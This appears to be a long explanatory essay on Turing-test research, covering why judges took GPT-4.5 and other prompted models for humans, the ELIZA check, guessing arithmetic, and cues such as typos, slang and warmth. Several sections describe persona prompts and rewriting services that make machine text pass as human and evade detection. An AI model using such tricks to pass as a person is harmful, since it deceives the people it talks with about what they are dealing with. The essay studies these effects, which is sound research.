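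An example from the paper shows how far a text optimised for judges' rules of thumb can be from real human writing. A human freelancer's profile describes 19 years in journalism, the publications that carried the work, and a later post as managing editor. An optimised machine profile for the same site introduces a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa who likes telling stories and making people laugh. It is full of family details and first-person statements, which judges treated as signs of a human writer, but it says almost nothing about what she could do for a client and looks rather unlike a freelancer's profile.

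Predictors with 58% accuracy could move the verdicts so far because their accuracy is an average over all profiles, and most profiles give a judge few reasons to lean either way. Selection keeps only the extreme cases, in which several cues point towards a person at once. A rule that has a small effect on the typical verdict can therefore have a large effect on texts chosen because they fit it.

Jakesch and colleagues did not put human profiles through the same selection. Had they shown only the fifth of real profiles that best fitted the judges' rules, those would presumably also have scored well above 52%. The paper's phrase "more human than human" therefore means more human than the average person's profile. The experiment also leaves open which rules produced the result. Even judges who used only valid cues could rate machine profiles as more human than people's if the machine profiles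 were selected for having less nonsense and repetition. The experiment shows that verdicts follow rules and that a machine can be fitted to those rules, but showing that the rules are bad still requires the comparison with cue validity.

### Predictable judges and "AI accents"

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that these heuristics make human judgement of machine text "predictable and manipulable". They propose treating the judges' failure as a sign of human vulnerability rather than a measure of machine intelligence, because writing about one's family makes a profile seem more human but takes no advance in intelligence. They warn that fraudsters could exploit this vulnerability.

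Shulman and colleagues describe a theory of online signals that helps explain why such rules are easy to exploit. A signal is honest when faking it is hard or takes a lot of effort or money, as with a verified account. A machine can mention a wife and two children with no effort. Before machines could write fluently, readers had little reason to ask how easy such a remark was to produce, because only a person could have written it.

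One remedy is to change the machines so that people's rules become correct. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write in a recognisable "AI accent", using language that people already associate with machines and avoiding language that people wrongly take as human. In the Stanford HAI article, Hancock compared this accent to hearing which part of England someone comes from, which takes a listener no effort. He added that developers could combine an accent with a watermark in the text that software can detect.

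The advantage of giving AI an accent is that nobody has to pay attention to a notice. Jakesch and colleagues observe that people largely ignore standard disclosures, and that labelling every message would make little sense when software has only corrected the spelling. An accent would also not make a chatbot less useful. But it depends entirely on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Someone who wants to deceive could select texts without an accent, just as Jakesch and colleagues selected texts that seemed human. An accent could therefore help people recognise an honest company's chatbot, but it would not stop a fraudster, and it might make things worse if people came to assume that any text without the accent was human.

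### From short profiles to conversation

The judges in these experiments were mostly American crowd workers, who typically spent about 14 seconds on each profile. They read a finished text of at most 90 words and could not ask its writer anything. A judge in a Turing test chooses the questions and has several minutes, so cues that mattered in a dating profile may matter much less there. Jakesch and colleagues limit their findings to the models and popular beliefs of the time, although they doubt that people's intuitions will ever adapt to machine writing without help.

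The list of cues is likely to change. Laubrock's experiments with language models as judges show how a rule can be right for one kind of text and wrong for another. After he added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to one model's training, it became better at telling human from machine authorship in German newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages were reversed. Laubrock's judges were machines, so this is only an analogy for human readers, but it is a reason not to apply the 15 cues unchanged to live conversation.

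Later work with newer models supports parts of the view. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave Czech readers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. At first, the readers expected machine text to be more rigid in style than it was, and they misjudged its readability. Shulman and colleagues found that people judging health advice relied on unreliable signals, and did so more for advice about diabetes than about back pain.

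Accuracy has stayed low too. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell articles by six language models from articles by people. There are still detectable differences between human and AI writing, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest current models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. The signs of human authorship these models cite include precise factual details that tie a claim to a particular case. The paper cautions that the cues the models mention may not be reliable evidence of who wrote a text. It is also unclear whether a human judge could use them.

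The Turing tests themselves contain a cruder version of the selection step, since Jones and Bergen searched for the best prompt by how often judges took its writing for human. That search could have found a better imitation of a person, or it could have found the judges' mistaken rules. The win rate alone cannot show which, because Jones and Bergen did not first measure which cues led to the judges' verdicts. The rule about grammatical errors in Jakesch and colleagues' table does not explain the wins, since judges in 2022 took such errors as a sign of a machine, whereas the persona that later beat real people misspelled words freely.

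## The view that careless judges and weak tests explain the result

The idea that judges follow mistaken rules assumes that they took some care over their verdicts, which a sceptic can doubt. The judges took part for course credit or pay, spent a few minutes on each game and lost nothing by being wrong. Many may have clicked on one witness or the other just to reach the next round. Turing raised a similar worry in a discussion in 1952. He proposed that each jury should judge many times and sometimes meet a real person, so that its members would not answer "It must be a machine" every time "without proper consideration".

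### Time, incentives and the choice of prompt

A sceptic could object to much in the three-party test. Judges had to divide a few minutes between two conversations, and they spent much of that time on small talk. Jones and Bergen classified the judges' questions and found that judges asked about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of games, but tested knowledge or reasoning, the abilities Turing expected them to probe, in only 12%.

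Jones and Bergen's five-minute test is as long as the one Turing mentioned. But they point out that he left most of the other conditions open, including whether the judges should be experts or laypeople and what incentives the participants should have. A test can therefore fit his description and still be easy to pass.

Jones and Bergen did not pay judges for being right, and they suggest that future studies could try incentives. The best evidence so far on whether money would help comes from Jakesch and colleagues' study of online profiles, in which a bonus for accuracy made no noticeable difference. This counts somewhat against the objection, but those judges could only read a finished text more carefully, while a motivated judge in a conversation could also ask better questions.

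The choice of prompt also gave the machines an advantage. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona prompt in a trial run, while the human witnesses had no chance to find out what makes a person seem human.

This head start counts against the charge that judges were careless, though, because selecting a prompt in advance works only if judges react to it consistently. If judges had been clicking at random, no prompt would have been better than any other, and the one that happened to win the trial would have fallen back to about 50% in new games. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won well over half its new games in both populations.

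### Stricter tests of older models

A sceptic can also point to tests in which judges did much better. Jones and Bergen cite two 2025 studies, one by Restrepo Echavarría and one by Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck, in which judges in three-party tests caught older language models about 90% of the time or more.

Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games with ChatGPT-4, using different judges and human witnesses, and the judges identified the human in nine. Guessing would produce nine or more correct answers in ten games only about 1% of the time, so these judges were almost certainly not guessing. But ten games are too few to estimate their accuracy precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

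Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, replies to Restrepo Echavarría's paper of the same main title. He disputes its claim that nobody had yet carried out a minimally serious Turing test and rejects its conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails.

Temtsin and colleagues argued that none of the studies claiming that language models had passed the Turing test had faithfully applied Turing's instructions. They tested GPT-4-Turbo by following those instructions as closely as they could, with no limit on the length of a game. Their criticism was aimed partly at two-party tests, and they made it before Jones and Bergen published their three-party results.

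These results don't quite undermine the 73%, because the careful judges and the hurried ones faced different machines. Jones and Bergen's own judges picked the real person over GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, in 79% of games when it had no persona. Judges with that accuracy would get at least nine out of ten right about a third of the time, so Restrepo Echavarría's result is roughly what one would expect from ordinary judges facing that kind of machine. The figure for GPT-4-Turbo is harder to match. Unlimited time may have helped those judges, but so may a weaker or less well-prompted model.

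Restrepo Echavarría also asked his judges how they had recognized the machine, and they said it had answered more intelligently than the human. The persona prompt removes this clue by instructing the model to act as though it knew little. Neither test included GPT-4.5, so patient judges might still identify it even when it plays the persona.

### How convincing the human witnesses were

In a three-party test, a machine can win because it is convincing or because the person it is compared with is not. People with no reason to make an effort may give short, dull replies, even though honest answers should be enough to seem human, and judges may then prefer almost any lively alternative.

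*Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015), by Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, computer scientists at Coventry University, presents full transcripts from tests held at Bletchley Park in June 2012 in which judges took hidden people for machines. Warwick and Shah call this mistake the confederate effect, a confederate being the hidden person who competes with the machine. In an article on OpenMind, they explain that the hidden people in their five-minute tests were unpaid and had no incentive to behave in any particular way. The judges could ask anything as long as they were polite.

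Warwick told Live Science that people "very often" get classed as machines. The transcripts alone can't establish how often, because Warwick and Shah chose them to illustrate the mistake. The public and the controlled two-party tests provide better evidence, and about a third of their verdicts on real people were wrong.

Suspicion explains some of this, since a judge who expects a machine can easily mistake a tired or brief person for one. According to Science 2.0, a news site that summarised the paper, judges often took humour as a sign of a machine, and chatbot designers should make their programs answer directly and not know too much. These points come from a small set of transcripts, so they are weak evidence about judges in general, but they show how an honest person could be mistaken for a machine.

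Some older tests also let judges remain undecided, a weakness that the three-party test avoids. Warwick told Live Science that a few of his chatbots broke down and said nothing, so the judge could never say that the witness was a machine. He observed that even a rock could pass if a machine passes whenever the judge fails to identify it for certain. Warwick and Shah also studied tests at the Royal Society in which thirty judges compared a person and a machine side by side, and in some of the transcripts they discuss, the judge could not say for certain which was which. Under Jones and Bergen's rules, an undecided judge still has to pick one witness, so indecision pulls a machine's win rate towards 50% and cannot lift it above that.

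### ELIZA as a check on the judges

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to test whether the judges were careless. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the program in 1966. ELIZA has no model of what a conversation is about. It searches a message for keywords and applies fixed rules to produce a reply, often by turning the person's own words into a question, as a psychotherapist might. Jones and Bergen used a modern copy that follows Weizenbaum's therapist script.

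Attentive judges should recognise ELIZA as a program most of the time, while judges clicking at random should pick it as the human in half its games, like any other witness. ELIZA therefore serves as a manipulation check, a condition with a known answer that shows whether the experiment can detect a difference between witnesses.

ELIZA has done badly in every version of the test.

| Test | ELIZA judged human | Other witnesses judged human |
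|---|---|---|
| Public two-party test | 22% | GPT-3.5 20%, real people 66% |
| Controlled two-party test | 22% | GPT-4 54%, real people 67% |
| Three-party test, five minutes | 23% | GPT-4o without persona 21%, GPT-4.5 with persona 73% |
| Three-party test, fifteen minutes | 17% | GPT-5 with persona 59% |

The first row comes from *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* and the second from the controlled study by Jones and Bergen. The rows aren't strictly comparable because two-party and three-party percentages measure different things, but in both, judges recognised ELIZA as a machine far more often than not. In the five-minute three-party test, ELIZA's win rate was significantly below half among both undergraduates (18%) and Prolific workers (27%) (p < 0.001 for each).

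The same pool of judges chose the person over ELIZA in 77% of games and chose GPT-4.5 over the person in 73%. Their success against ELIZA is hard to reconcile with general inattention, and it makes the GPT-4.5 result more striking.

A sceptic can reply that ELIZA is a very easy check on the judges. It repeats itself, dodges questions and misses the point, so a judge could notice that something was off after two messages while paying little attention. Jones and Bergen claim only that the check shows the judges and the design were sensitive enough to detect differences "in principle". Passing it means that most judges read the messages, but they could have done so without thinking hard about them.

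### Why some judges chose ELIZA

Sceptics can also argue that 23% is a lot of people for ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to fool. GPT-4o without a persona did about as well as ELIZA, and so did GPT-3.5 in the public test. Without a persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA among either undergraduates or Prolific workers. If the test measured how good a machine's conversation is, modern language models should have done far better than ELIZA.

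An old explanation for such results is the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to very simple programs. Jones and Bergen grant that some of their judges may have been gullible or inattentive. But many of the reasons judges gave for choosing ELIZA suggest something else. One wrote that the witness was sarcastic, and another wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges had read the messages, and ELIZA did not fit their idea of an AI, which was presumably the polite, helpful kind of assistant that millions of people now use.

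Judges' expectations of AI explain why ELIZA could keep up with far better programs. When GPT-4o had no persona, judges rejected it because it behaved as people expect an AI to behave. ELIZA lost most games because its replies made little sense, but it won some because it didn't behave like a modern chatbot and its rudeness seemed human. It would probably have done worse if judges had never used ChatGPT.

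ELIZA's wins are an unreliable measure of carelessness because some come from guessing and others from attentive judges who reasoned badly. Counting them all as guesses is the assumption most favourable to the view that judges were careless.

### How much guessing the scores allow

Suppose that in some share *g* of games the judge does not care and flips a coin. In the remaining games the judge pays attention and picks the machine in some share *a*. The machine's win rate is then

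win rate = *g*/2 + (1 − *g*) × *a*

The first term is the half of the coin flips that the machine wins. Guessing could explain the most ELIZA wins if attentive judges never pick it, so that *a* is zero and every win is a coin flip. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games (23.3%) in the five-minute test, so at most about 47% of verdicts, twice its win rate, were guesses.

If careless judges account for all of ELIZA's wins, and 47% of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 were guesses too, then guessing would account for about 23.5 of GPT-4.5's 73 percentage points. The other 49.5 points must have come from the 53% of judges who were paying attention, who therefore picked GPT-4.5 over a real person about 93% of the time.

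The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of guessing.

| Share of verdicts that were guesses | Share of attentive judges who picked GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 40% | 88% |
| 47% | 93% |
| 54% | almost 100% |

Careless judges who guess at random pull a win rate towards 50% and can never push it past. So if some of the judges behind the 73% were guessing, the others must have been wrong more than 73% of the time. The more judges who guessed, the higher the error rate among the rest must have been.

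The table stops at 54% because GPT-4.5 lost 27% of its games. It would lose about half of the verdicts decided by coin flip, so even if every loss was a coin flip, coin flips can't have decided more than about 54% of verdicts. This limit does not depend on ELIZA.

The calculation assumes that judges who don't care pick the machine half the time, which holds if the software places the machine on the left or right at random. It also assumes that attentive judges never pick ELIZA, which is false, since some who picked it called it sarcastic or rude. Some of ELIZA's wins were therefore not guesses, so the share of guesses is probably below 47% and the error rate among attentive judges is somewhere between 73% and 93%.

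The assumption most open to challenge is that judges guess equally often whichever machine they face. The same kinds of people faced ELIZA and GPT-4.5, but even a judge who is willing to make an effort may give up and guess when the two witnesses seem alike, and that would happen more often with GPT-4.5. The share of guesses in GPT-4.5's games could then be above 47%, though not above 54%, and the judges who didn't guess would have had to be wrong practically every time.

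Calculating the two populations separately changes the results slightly. Among undergraduates, ELIZA won 18% of its games, so at most 37% of verdicts were guesses. If that many were, about 80% of the attentive judges picked GPT-4.5. Among Prolific workers, ELIZA's 27% win rate would allow up to 55% guesses, but GPT-4.5's 76% allows no more than 49%. So if Prolific judges guessed equally often against both machines, guessing could have given ELIZA at most about 24% of its games. It won about two more of its 73 games than that, which could easily be chance but fits with the evidence that some people chose ELIZA on purpose.

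In the fifteen-minute test, judges picked ELIZA as the human 17% of the time, so at most 34% of verdicts were guesses, assuming guesses split evenly. Judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time, which means that between 59% and 64% of attentive judges picked it. Guessing can therefore hide only a small part of the attentive judges' error in this test.

Besides judges who guessed at random, some may have misread the question and clicked on the witness they believed to be the machine. Such judges could produce a score below one half even though they had identified the machine correctly. But they would have made the same mistake with ELIZA. If nearly everyone could recognise ELIZA, then at most about 23% of judges misread the question. If the rest had recognised GPT-4.5 as a machine just as reliably, it would also have won about 23% of its games.

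Carelessness in this sense, whether guessing or confusion about the question, therefore cannot explain why judges were right in only 27% of games, and can only have weakened the effect of whatever does explain it.

### Haste

A careless judge doesn't necessarily guess at random. Someone who wants to finish quickly may pick whichever witness makes the first joke or spelling mistake, without asking whether that is good evidence. Hurried judges who share this habit will make the same errors, so the errors don't cancel out as they would with random guessing. If the habit favours the machine, accuracy falls below 50%, possibly far below.

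Judges' success in rejecting ELIZA does not rule out this kind of carelessness, because ELIZA's superficial flaws are enough to identify it as a machine. A judge could use the same shallow rule in every game, get ELIZA right and get GPT-4.5 wrong. The strongest version of the sceptic's explanation is therefore that five minutes of small talk lead people to judge on first impressions, and that a persona prompt is a good way to create one.

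The evidence on time gives this explanation modest support. In the fairest comparison, Prolific workers chose ELIZA as the human 27% of the time in the five-minute version of the test and 17% in the fifteen-minute version. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the extra time made no difference, so it is suggestive at best. Undergraduates chose ELIZA 18% of the time with only five minutes, which suggests that who the judges are may matter as much as how long they have.

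Within the five-minute games, the pattern was reversed for ELIZA, with judges less accurate in longer games (p = 0.04). Judges who recognised ELIZA at once may have given their verdict and left, so the long games would mostly be those in which the judge was already unsure. This seems more likely than longer conversations making ELIZA seem more human.

In the fifteen-minute test nobody could leave early, and judges still picked GPT-5 over a real person more than half the time. If haste were the whole explanation, they should have done better than chance once they had no reason to hurry. But a longer test doesn't ensure that judges try harder, because a bored judge can fill the time with more small talk. Paying judges for correct verdicts would test this better than extending the conversation again.

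If haste explains the result, the sceptic's view and the view that judges rely on misleading cues are much closer than they seem. On both views, a real difference between the witnesses led judges to the wrong answer. The views differ on whether people would make the same mistake if they tried harder.

### Weak human witnesses

The quality of the human witnesses could also explain the result. Guessing can't raise a machine's win rate above 50%, but unconvincing witnesses can, by an amount that depends on how unconvincing they were.

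If GPT-4.5 with the persona won only half its games against ordinary participants, the rest of its 73% win rate would have to come from people so bored or curt that they always lost. Those people would have to make up 46% of the witnesses, since the persona would also win half its games against the other 54%, and 46 plus 27 is 73. The same pool of people also played against GPT-4.5 without the persona. If 46% of them lost to any machine that could hold a conversation, that version should have won at least 46% of its games, but it won 36%.

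GPT-4o won only 21% of its games, so at most about a fifth of the witnesses can have been bad enough to lose to every fluent machine. If the persona had beaten all of those witnesses and won half its games against the rest, it would have won about 61% of the time, well short of 73%. These figures are rough because they come from modest numbers of games, but they suggest that such witnesses explain at most part of the persona's lead.

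A subtler weakness is harder to rule out. Participants who had nothing to gain by winning may have given plain answers that were good enough to beat GPT-4o, which was formal and over-helpful, but not the persona, which joked and used slang. This would not show up in win rates against other machines, because dull answers are a disadvantage only against a lively rival.

In some passages, Turing describes a version of the game in which a man and a machine both pretend to be a woman. The person would have to work harder, because neither witness could rely on being honest. Jones and Bergen think this would probably make the judge's task harder too. If so, the verdicts might not improve even though the person tries harder.

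The 2008 Loebner Prize included control pairs of two people or two machines among the usual pairs of one person and one machine. If a pool of human witnesses contains many dull people and a few lively ones, the lively ones should win most of their games against other people. The size of their advantage would indicate how much of GPT-4.5's lead comes from personality alone. A fair trial of GPT-4.5 would also pit the persona against people who had practised, or who would earn a bonus whenever a judge believed them.

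## Whether typos, slang and warmth drive the verdicts

If GPT-4.5 beat real people by joking and using slang, the judges' explanations should show some sign of it. Jones and Bergen asked every judge to explain the verdict and sorted the reasons into classes. The largest class, at 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or more "humanly" language. Another 23% concerned how the conversation went, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions or an exchange that flowed more smoothly than the other. Judges mentioned knowledge and reasoning much less often, and many reported only a gut feeling.

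Judges were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions or a witness's lack of knowledge, rather than style. One complained that a witness "always asks question back", as ELIZA does, so some of this accuracy probably comes from ELIZA being easy to identify. Lack of knowledge should be a weaker sign that a witness is human when the AI uses the persona, which also involves pretending to know little.

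None of this shows what caused the verdicts. A judge can choose on a hunch and then look for a reason to write down, and a typo is easier to cite than a vague sense that one conversation was flat. Finding out whether style changes verdicts requires an experiment that varies the style.

### One model under several prompts

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, compared several versions of GPT-4o. They used transcripts of 616 two-party conversations that undergraduates had held with GPT-4o, ELIZA or another student, in the study where students labelled GPT-4o human slightly more often than they did real people. Fifty new participants from the same population each read 50 transcripts and labelled every witness human or machine, for a total of 2,500 verdicts.

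The table shows results for the witnesses that appeared most often. The last column gives each machine's d′ against the real people, calculated from the pass rates.

| Witness | What the prompt asked for | Labelled human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, informal | Casual language with spelling and grammar errors | 84% | −0.38 |
| Real people | (no prompt) | 73% | |
| GPT-4o, sarcastic | A sarcastic, moody manner | 64% | +0.25 |
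| GPT-4o, minimal | Only to persuade the judge that it was human | 30% | +1.14 |
| ELIZA | (no prompt) | 12% | +1.79 |

In three of these rows, the same readers judged the same model, GPT-4o. They recognised it as AI fairly easily when it had the minimal prompt, but found it more human than the students when it had the informal prompt. If the d′ for the informal prompt held in a three-party test, judges would pick the real person only about 39% of the time.

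The gap between 84% and 73% is statistically significant (p = 0.001). But Rathi and colleagues tested it after seeing the data, and 50 people reading overlapping sets of transcripts provide less evidence than 2,500 independent verdicts would. The direction of the gap is therefore more certain than its size. The students who held the conversations erred in the same direction, but by less.

*Beyond Words* (2025) describes how typing behaviour distinguishes people from ChatGPT. People pause, mistype and correct themselves, while ChatGPT replies fast and almost without hesitation. The readers in this experiment saw only finished transcripts, so the timing of the replies can't have influenced them, and the words alone were enough to mislead them.

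The judges' reasons fit the pass rates. Judges who called a witness a machine cited formality, perfect grammar, excessive politeness, a lack of personality and trying too hard. Those who called a witness human cited an informal tone, a plausible character and a convincing backstory. One student who talked to the informal GPT-4o was sure it was human because it used "texting language", such as "hbu" (how about you) and "prob". Another was sure a fellow student was a machine, partly because the witness claimed to bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving party.

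GPT-4o made much the same mistake when Rathi and colleagues had it read the transcripts. It labelled the informal version of itself human 95% of the time, and it cited informality and humour as human signs more often than people did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o also labelled 92% of the real people human.

But a model that follows the informal prompt changes its vocabulary, its punctuation and probably its topics as well as its spelling, and the readers could have responded to any of these.

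### Typos on their own

Experiments that vary only the typos in a message give mixed results. *Imperfectly Human* reports five main experiments on online customer service, with 3,399 participants including those in supplementary and pilot studies. Participants rated agents who corrected a typo as more human than agents who made no typos or left one uncorrected. They also rated them as more helpful than agents who made no typos. Most of the effect seems to come from the correction, perhaps because it suggests that someone reread their own message.

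Participants in an older experiment found a respondent less human when its answers contained typos. The respondent was a researcher posing as a chatbot and answering a fixed set of questions. *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, a study of dialogues from the Loebner Prize, found no apparent effect of spelling or grammar mistakes. The judges rated witnesses more human when they wrote more and used more sophisticated words, nearly the opposite of the terse, slangy character that was later judged human more often than real people.

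A likely reason for the change is that judges now expect machines to write cleanly. When most chatbots were clumsy, an error was as likely to come from bad software as from a tired person, and some judges of online profiles in the study by Jakesch and colleagues still reasoned that way. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared a small set of unedited ChatGPT texts with human ones. Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, found no mistakes in ChatGPT's texts and several in the human ones, so a typo had become a valid sign of a person.

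Typos are a valid sign of a human writer only as long as nobody asks the machine for them. The same study ran ChatGPT's texts through Undetectable.AI, a service that rewrites machine text to pass as human. The rewritten texts did not differ significantly from the human texts in their number of mistakes, although with ten texts of each kind only a large difference would have shown up.

For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to ethical dilemmas, with short justifications, from people and from two GPT-3.5 models. New participants, who earned a few cents for each correct verdict, judged whether a person or an AI had written each answer. They were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. They were more likely to suspect AI when an answer was longer, had no typos or lacked first-person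 language.

Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and include typos, until they no longer differed from the human answers in length or number of typos. New judges were less accurate on every kind of dilemma but did better than chance. They still treated typos as a sign of a human writer, if slightly less than before, even though typos were now equally common in the AI and human answers.

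This experiment changed length and typos together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of typos on accuracy. But it does separate how useful a cue is from how much judges rely on it, and it shows that judges kept relying on the cue after it stopped being useful. If a machine makes typos exactly as often as people do, a judge who relies on typos will be right 50% of the time. Relying on typos pushes accuracy below 50% only if the machine makes more typos than the people it is compared with.

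The transcripts that Rathi and colleagues used would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could correct the spelling and capitalization in the informal GPT-4o's messages, change nothing else, and show both versions to new readers. If the 84% barely changed, the slang or the character would be driving the verdicts, and the typos would matter little.

### Colloquial Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, recorded the cue behind each verdict and whether the verdict was right. They ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. Participants came from a Tampere University database, and the machine was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. They had expected the model to struggle because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. They preregistered the prediction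 that judges would beat chance.

Each of the 36 participants who finished was a judge and a human witness at the same time, on one screen. The judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to the model, and both answers appeared together. The judge then picked the respondent they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. The judge gave a final verdict after at least three rounds. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

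Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions. They described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would let a language model imitate a person credibly. They added only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human witness's. The prompt is similar to the persona that Jones and Bergen wrote. It describes a young adult who types quickly on a phone, uses everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists. Jones and Bergen had inferred from the minimal prompt's poor results that models cannot easily work out which behaviour seems human. When asked directly, this newer model produced a description close to what they had found by trial.

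Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts with an identification ratio, the number of correct verdicts minus incorrect ones, divided by all verdicts. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 at chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong. They counted verdicts with the lowest confidence as undecided. Over the 178 rounds, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, which gives a ratio of −0.02. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which gives +0.03. The prediction failed, and the model passed by the preregistered criterion.

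When Segersven and Henttonen sorted the rounds by the reason the judge gave, the results looked quite different from the overall score. That score was at chance, which could come from judges who can't tell AI from people.

| Basis of the verdict | Rounds | Right minus wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language: slang, grammar, typos, expressions | 58 | −20 | −0.35 |
| A personal self: memories, tastes, emotions | 73 | +10 | +0.14 |
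| Known or presumed limits of AI | 24 | +7 | +0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −1 | −0.11 |

When judges relied on language, they were wrong much more often than right, and significantly worse than when they relied on anything else (p < 0.001). Thirty of the 36 judges used language at least once, and half of them started with it. When they looked for signs of a personal self, they did a little better than with the other approaches (p = 0.043). Looking for the limits of AI also seemed to help, but that result falls just short of significance. The judges were not blind to the differences, and as a group they were not misled, because these effects roughly cancelled out.

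Judges' accuracy suffered mostly from the belief that colloquial language is a sign of a human. Sixteen participants mentioned colloquial language as their criterion, in 23 rounds, and always read it this way. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. Someone guessing at random would get two or fewer right out of 17 about once in 850 attempts. In the other 155 rounds, judges were right 64 times and wrong 55 times, which is compatible with guessing.

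In an example from Segersven and Henttonen, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer said to stress less about what others think and to do the things you like, even if they are a bit embarrassing. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first as human because of a missing comma and the colloquial verb form "mee". The second answer was more specific and much odder, so a judge who had looked at the content might have hesitated.

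This example also helps reconcile the American and Finnish results. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, while the Finnish judges did better when they looked for a personal self. Jones and Bergen classified the questions that judges asked, whereas the table above classifies the reasons for their verdicts. The question about a ten-year-old self was about experience, but the judge based the verdict on grammar.

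The judges had some grounds for trusting language. Sociologists have long used the same game to study groups, with a human outsider trying to pass as a member, and Segersven and Henttonen report that language has consistently been the most accurate basis for a verdict in these studies. Human impostors give themselves away by getting the local way of speaking slightly wrong, a weakness a language model doesn't have. In an earlier test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen cite, the model handled climbing slang and facts easily but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

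The study is small, and sorting reasons into categories involves judgement. The two researchers initially disagreed on 69 of the 178 rounds and settled these by discussion. They singled out colloquial language after seeing the verdicts, because it was the most common linguistic criterion, so the 1-in-850 figure somewhat overstates the evidence for the effect. It is unclear how much the length instruction helped the model. Without it, the machine's answers might have been conspicuously long, which would have given judges a better cue than any they used. But the instruction also means that short answers cannot explain the misleading effect of colloquial language.

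### Whether tricks can win a direct comparison

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine cannot win a three-party test through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. The Finnish results can be used to test this argument.

Suppose a judge picks whichever witness uses slang and flips a coin if both do or neither does. Let *m* be the share of games in which the machine uses slang and *h* the share in which the human witness does, and suppose the two are independent. The machine wins outright when only it uses slang, loses outright when only the person does, and wins half the rest. Its win rate is therefore

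win rate = ½ + (*m* − *h*)/2

Suppose a judge picks whichever witness uses slang as the human, and guesses when both or neither do. If everyone uses slang, the machine wins 50% of its games and slang gives it no advantage. This is the case in which Jones and Bergen's argument holds. But if the machine always uses slang and only 54% of people do, it wins 73%, which is GPT-4.5's result. A machine that never used slang would win 23% against the same people, close to the 21% that GPT-4o managed without a persona. Other rules could produce the same percentages, so the match doesn't show how the judges decided. It does show that one crude rule is enough to make a fluent machine lose badly under one prompt and beat real people under another.

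The machine in this example seems more human than the person in most of its games, as Jones and Bergen say it must, but the judge has a poor idea of what makes someone seem human. A side-by-side comparison protects against a trick only if the person shows the same sign as often as the machine, and people who don't know what the judge is looking for have no reason to show it.

In the Finnish test, people did not write colloquially often enough for it to mark them as human. In 15 of the 17 rounds where a judge mentioned colloquial language and reached a clear verdict, the answer that stood out as more colloquial was the machine's. The model was following an instruction to write casually. The people who registered averaged 37 years of age, and the participants were answering questions in a university study, where many people would probably write more carefully than they would to a friend.

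The same reasoning may help explain why the young, slangy persona won more often among the older Prolific workers than among undergraduates. If older participants type less slang, *h* is lower and the machine's slang stands out more. But undergraduates were also better at spotting machines without a persona, so slang cannot explain the whole difference between the groups.

The judges' stated reasons put a rough limit on the effect of style. If style had decided only 27% of verdicts, and the rest had split evenly, a machine that always showed the favoured style against people who never did would have won about 64% of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so either style influenced more judges than mentioned it, or other cues also favoured GPT-4.5. The transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games are public, so a researcher could count how often each witness used slang, lowercase and typos, and check GPT-4.5's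 win rate in games where the person also used them.

A weaker version of their argument holds. Style can decide a comparison only if both witnesses otherwise make sense, and a version of ELIZA with spelling mistakes would presumably still lose most of its games. In the Finnish test, too, the machine won on language, but other cues gave it away often enough to bring its overall result back to chance. So fluent, sensible conversation brings a machine level with people, and judges' mistaken beliefs about style can then put it ahead.

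### Warmth

Judges might also favour a witness who is friendly and takes an interest in them, though the evidence for this is thinner. León-Domínguez and colleagues (2024), whom Jones and Bergen cite, report that people in a Turing test were more likely to mistake an AI agent for a human when it was prompted to be highly agreeable. *We Want The AIs We Work With To Make Mistakes*, a blog post that summarises the customer service experiments, reports that participants also found the agents who corrected a typo warmer. Since warmth and humanness rose together, the experiments can't show whether one caused the other.

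In chats between strangers, however, several results suggest that warmth can make a witness seem less human. The sarcastic, moody version of GPT-4o passed as human more than twice as often as the version whose minimal prompt didn't mention tone. Judges listed excessive politeness among their reasons for calling a witness a machine, and some picked ELIZA as human because it seemed rude. GPT-4.5 played an introverted, blunt character. When ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for imitating a Finn, it included one to avoid constant friendly validation.

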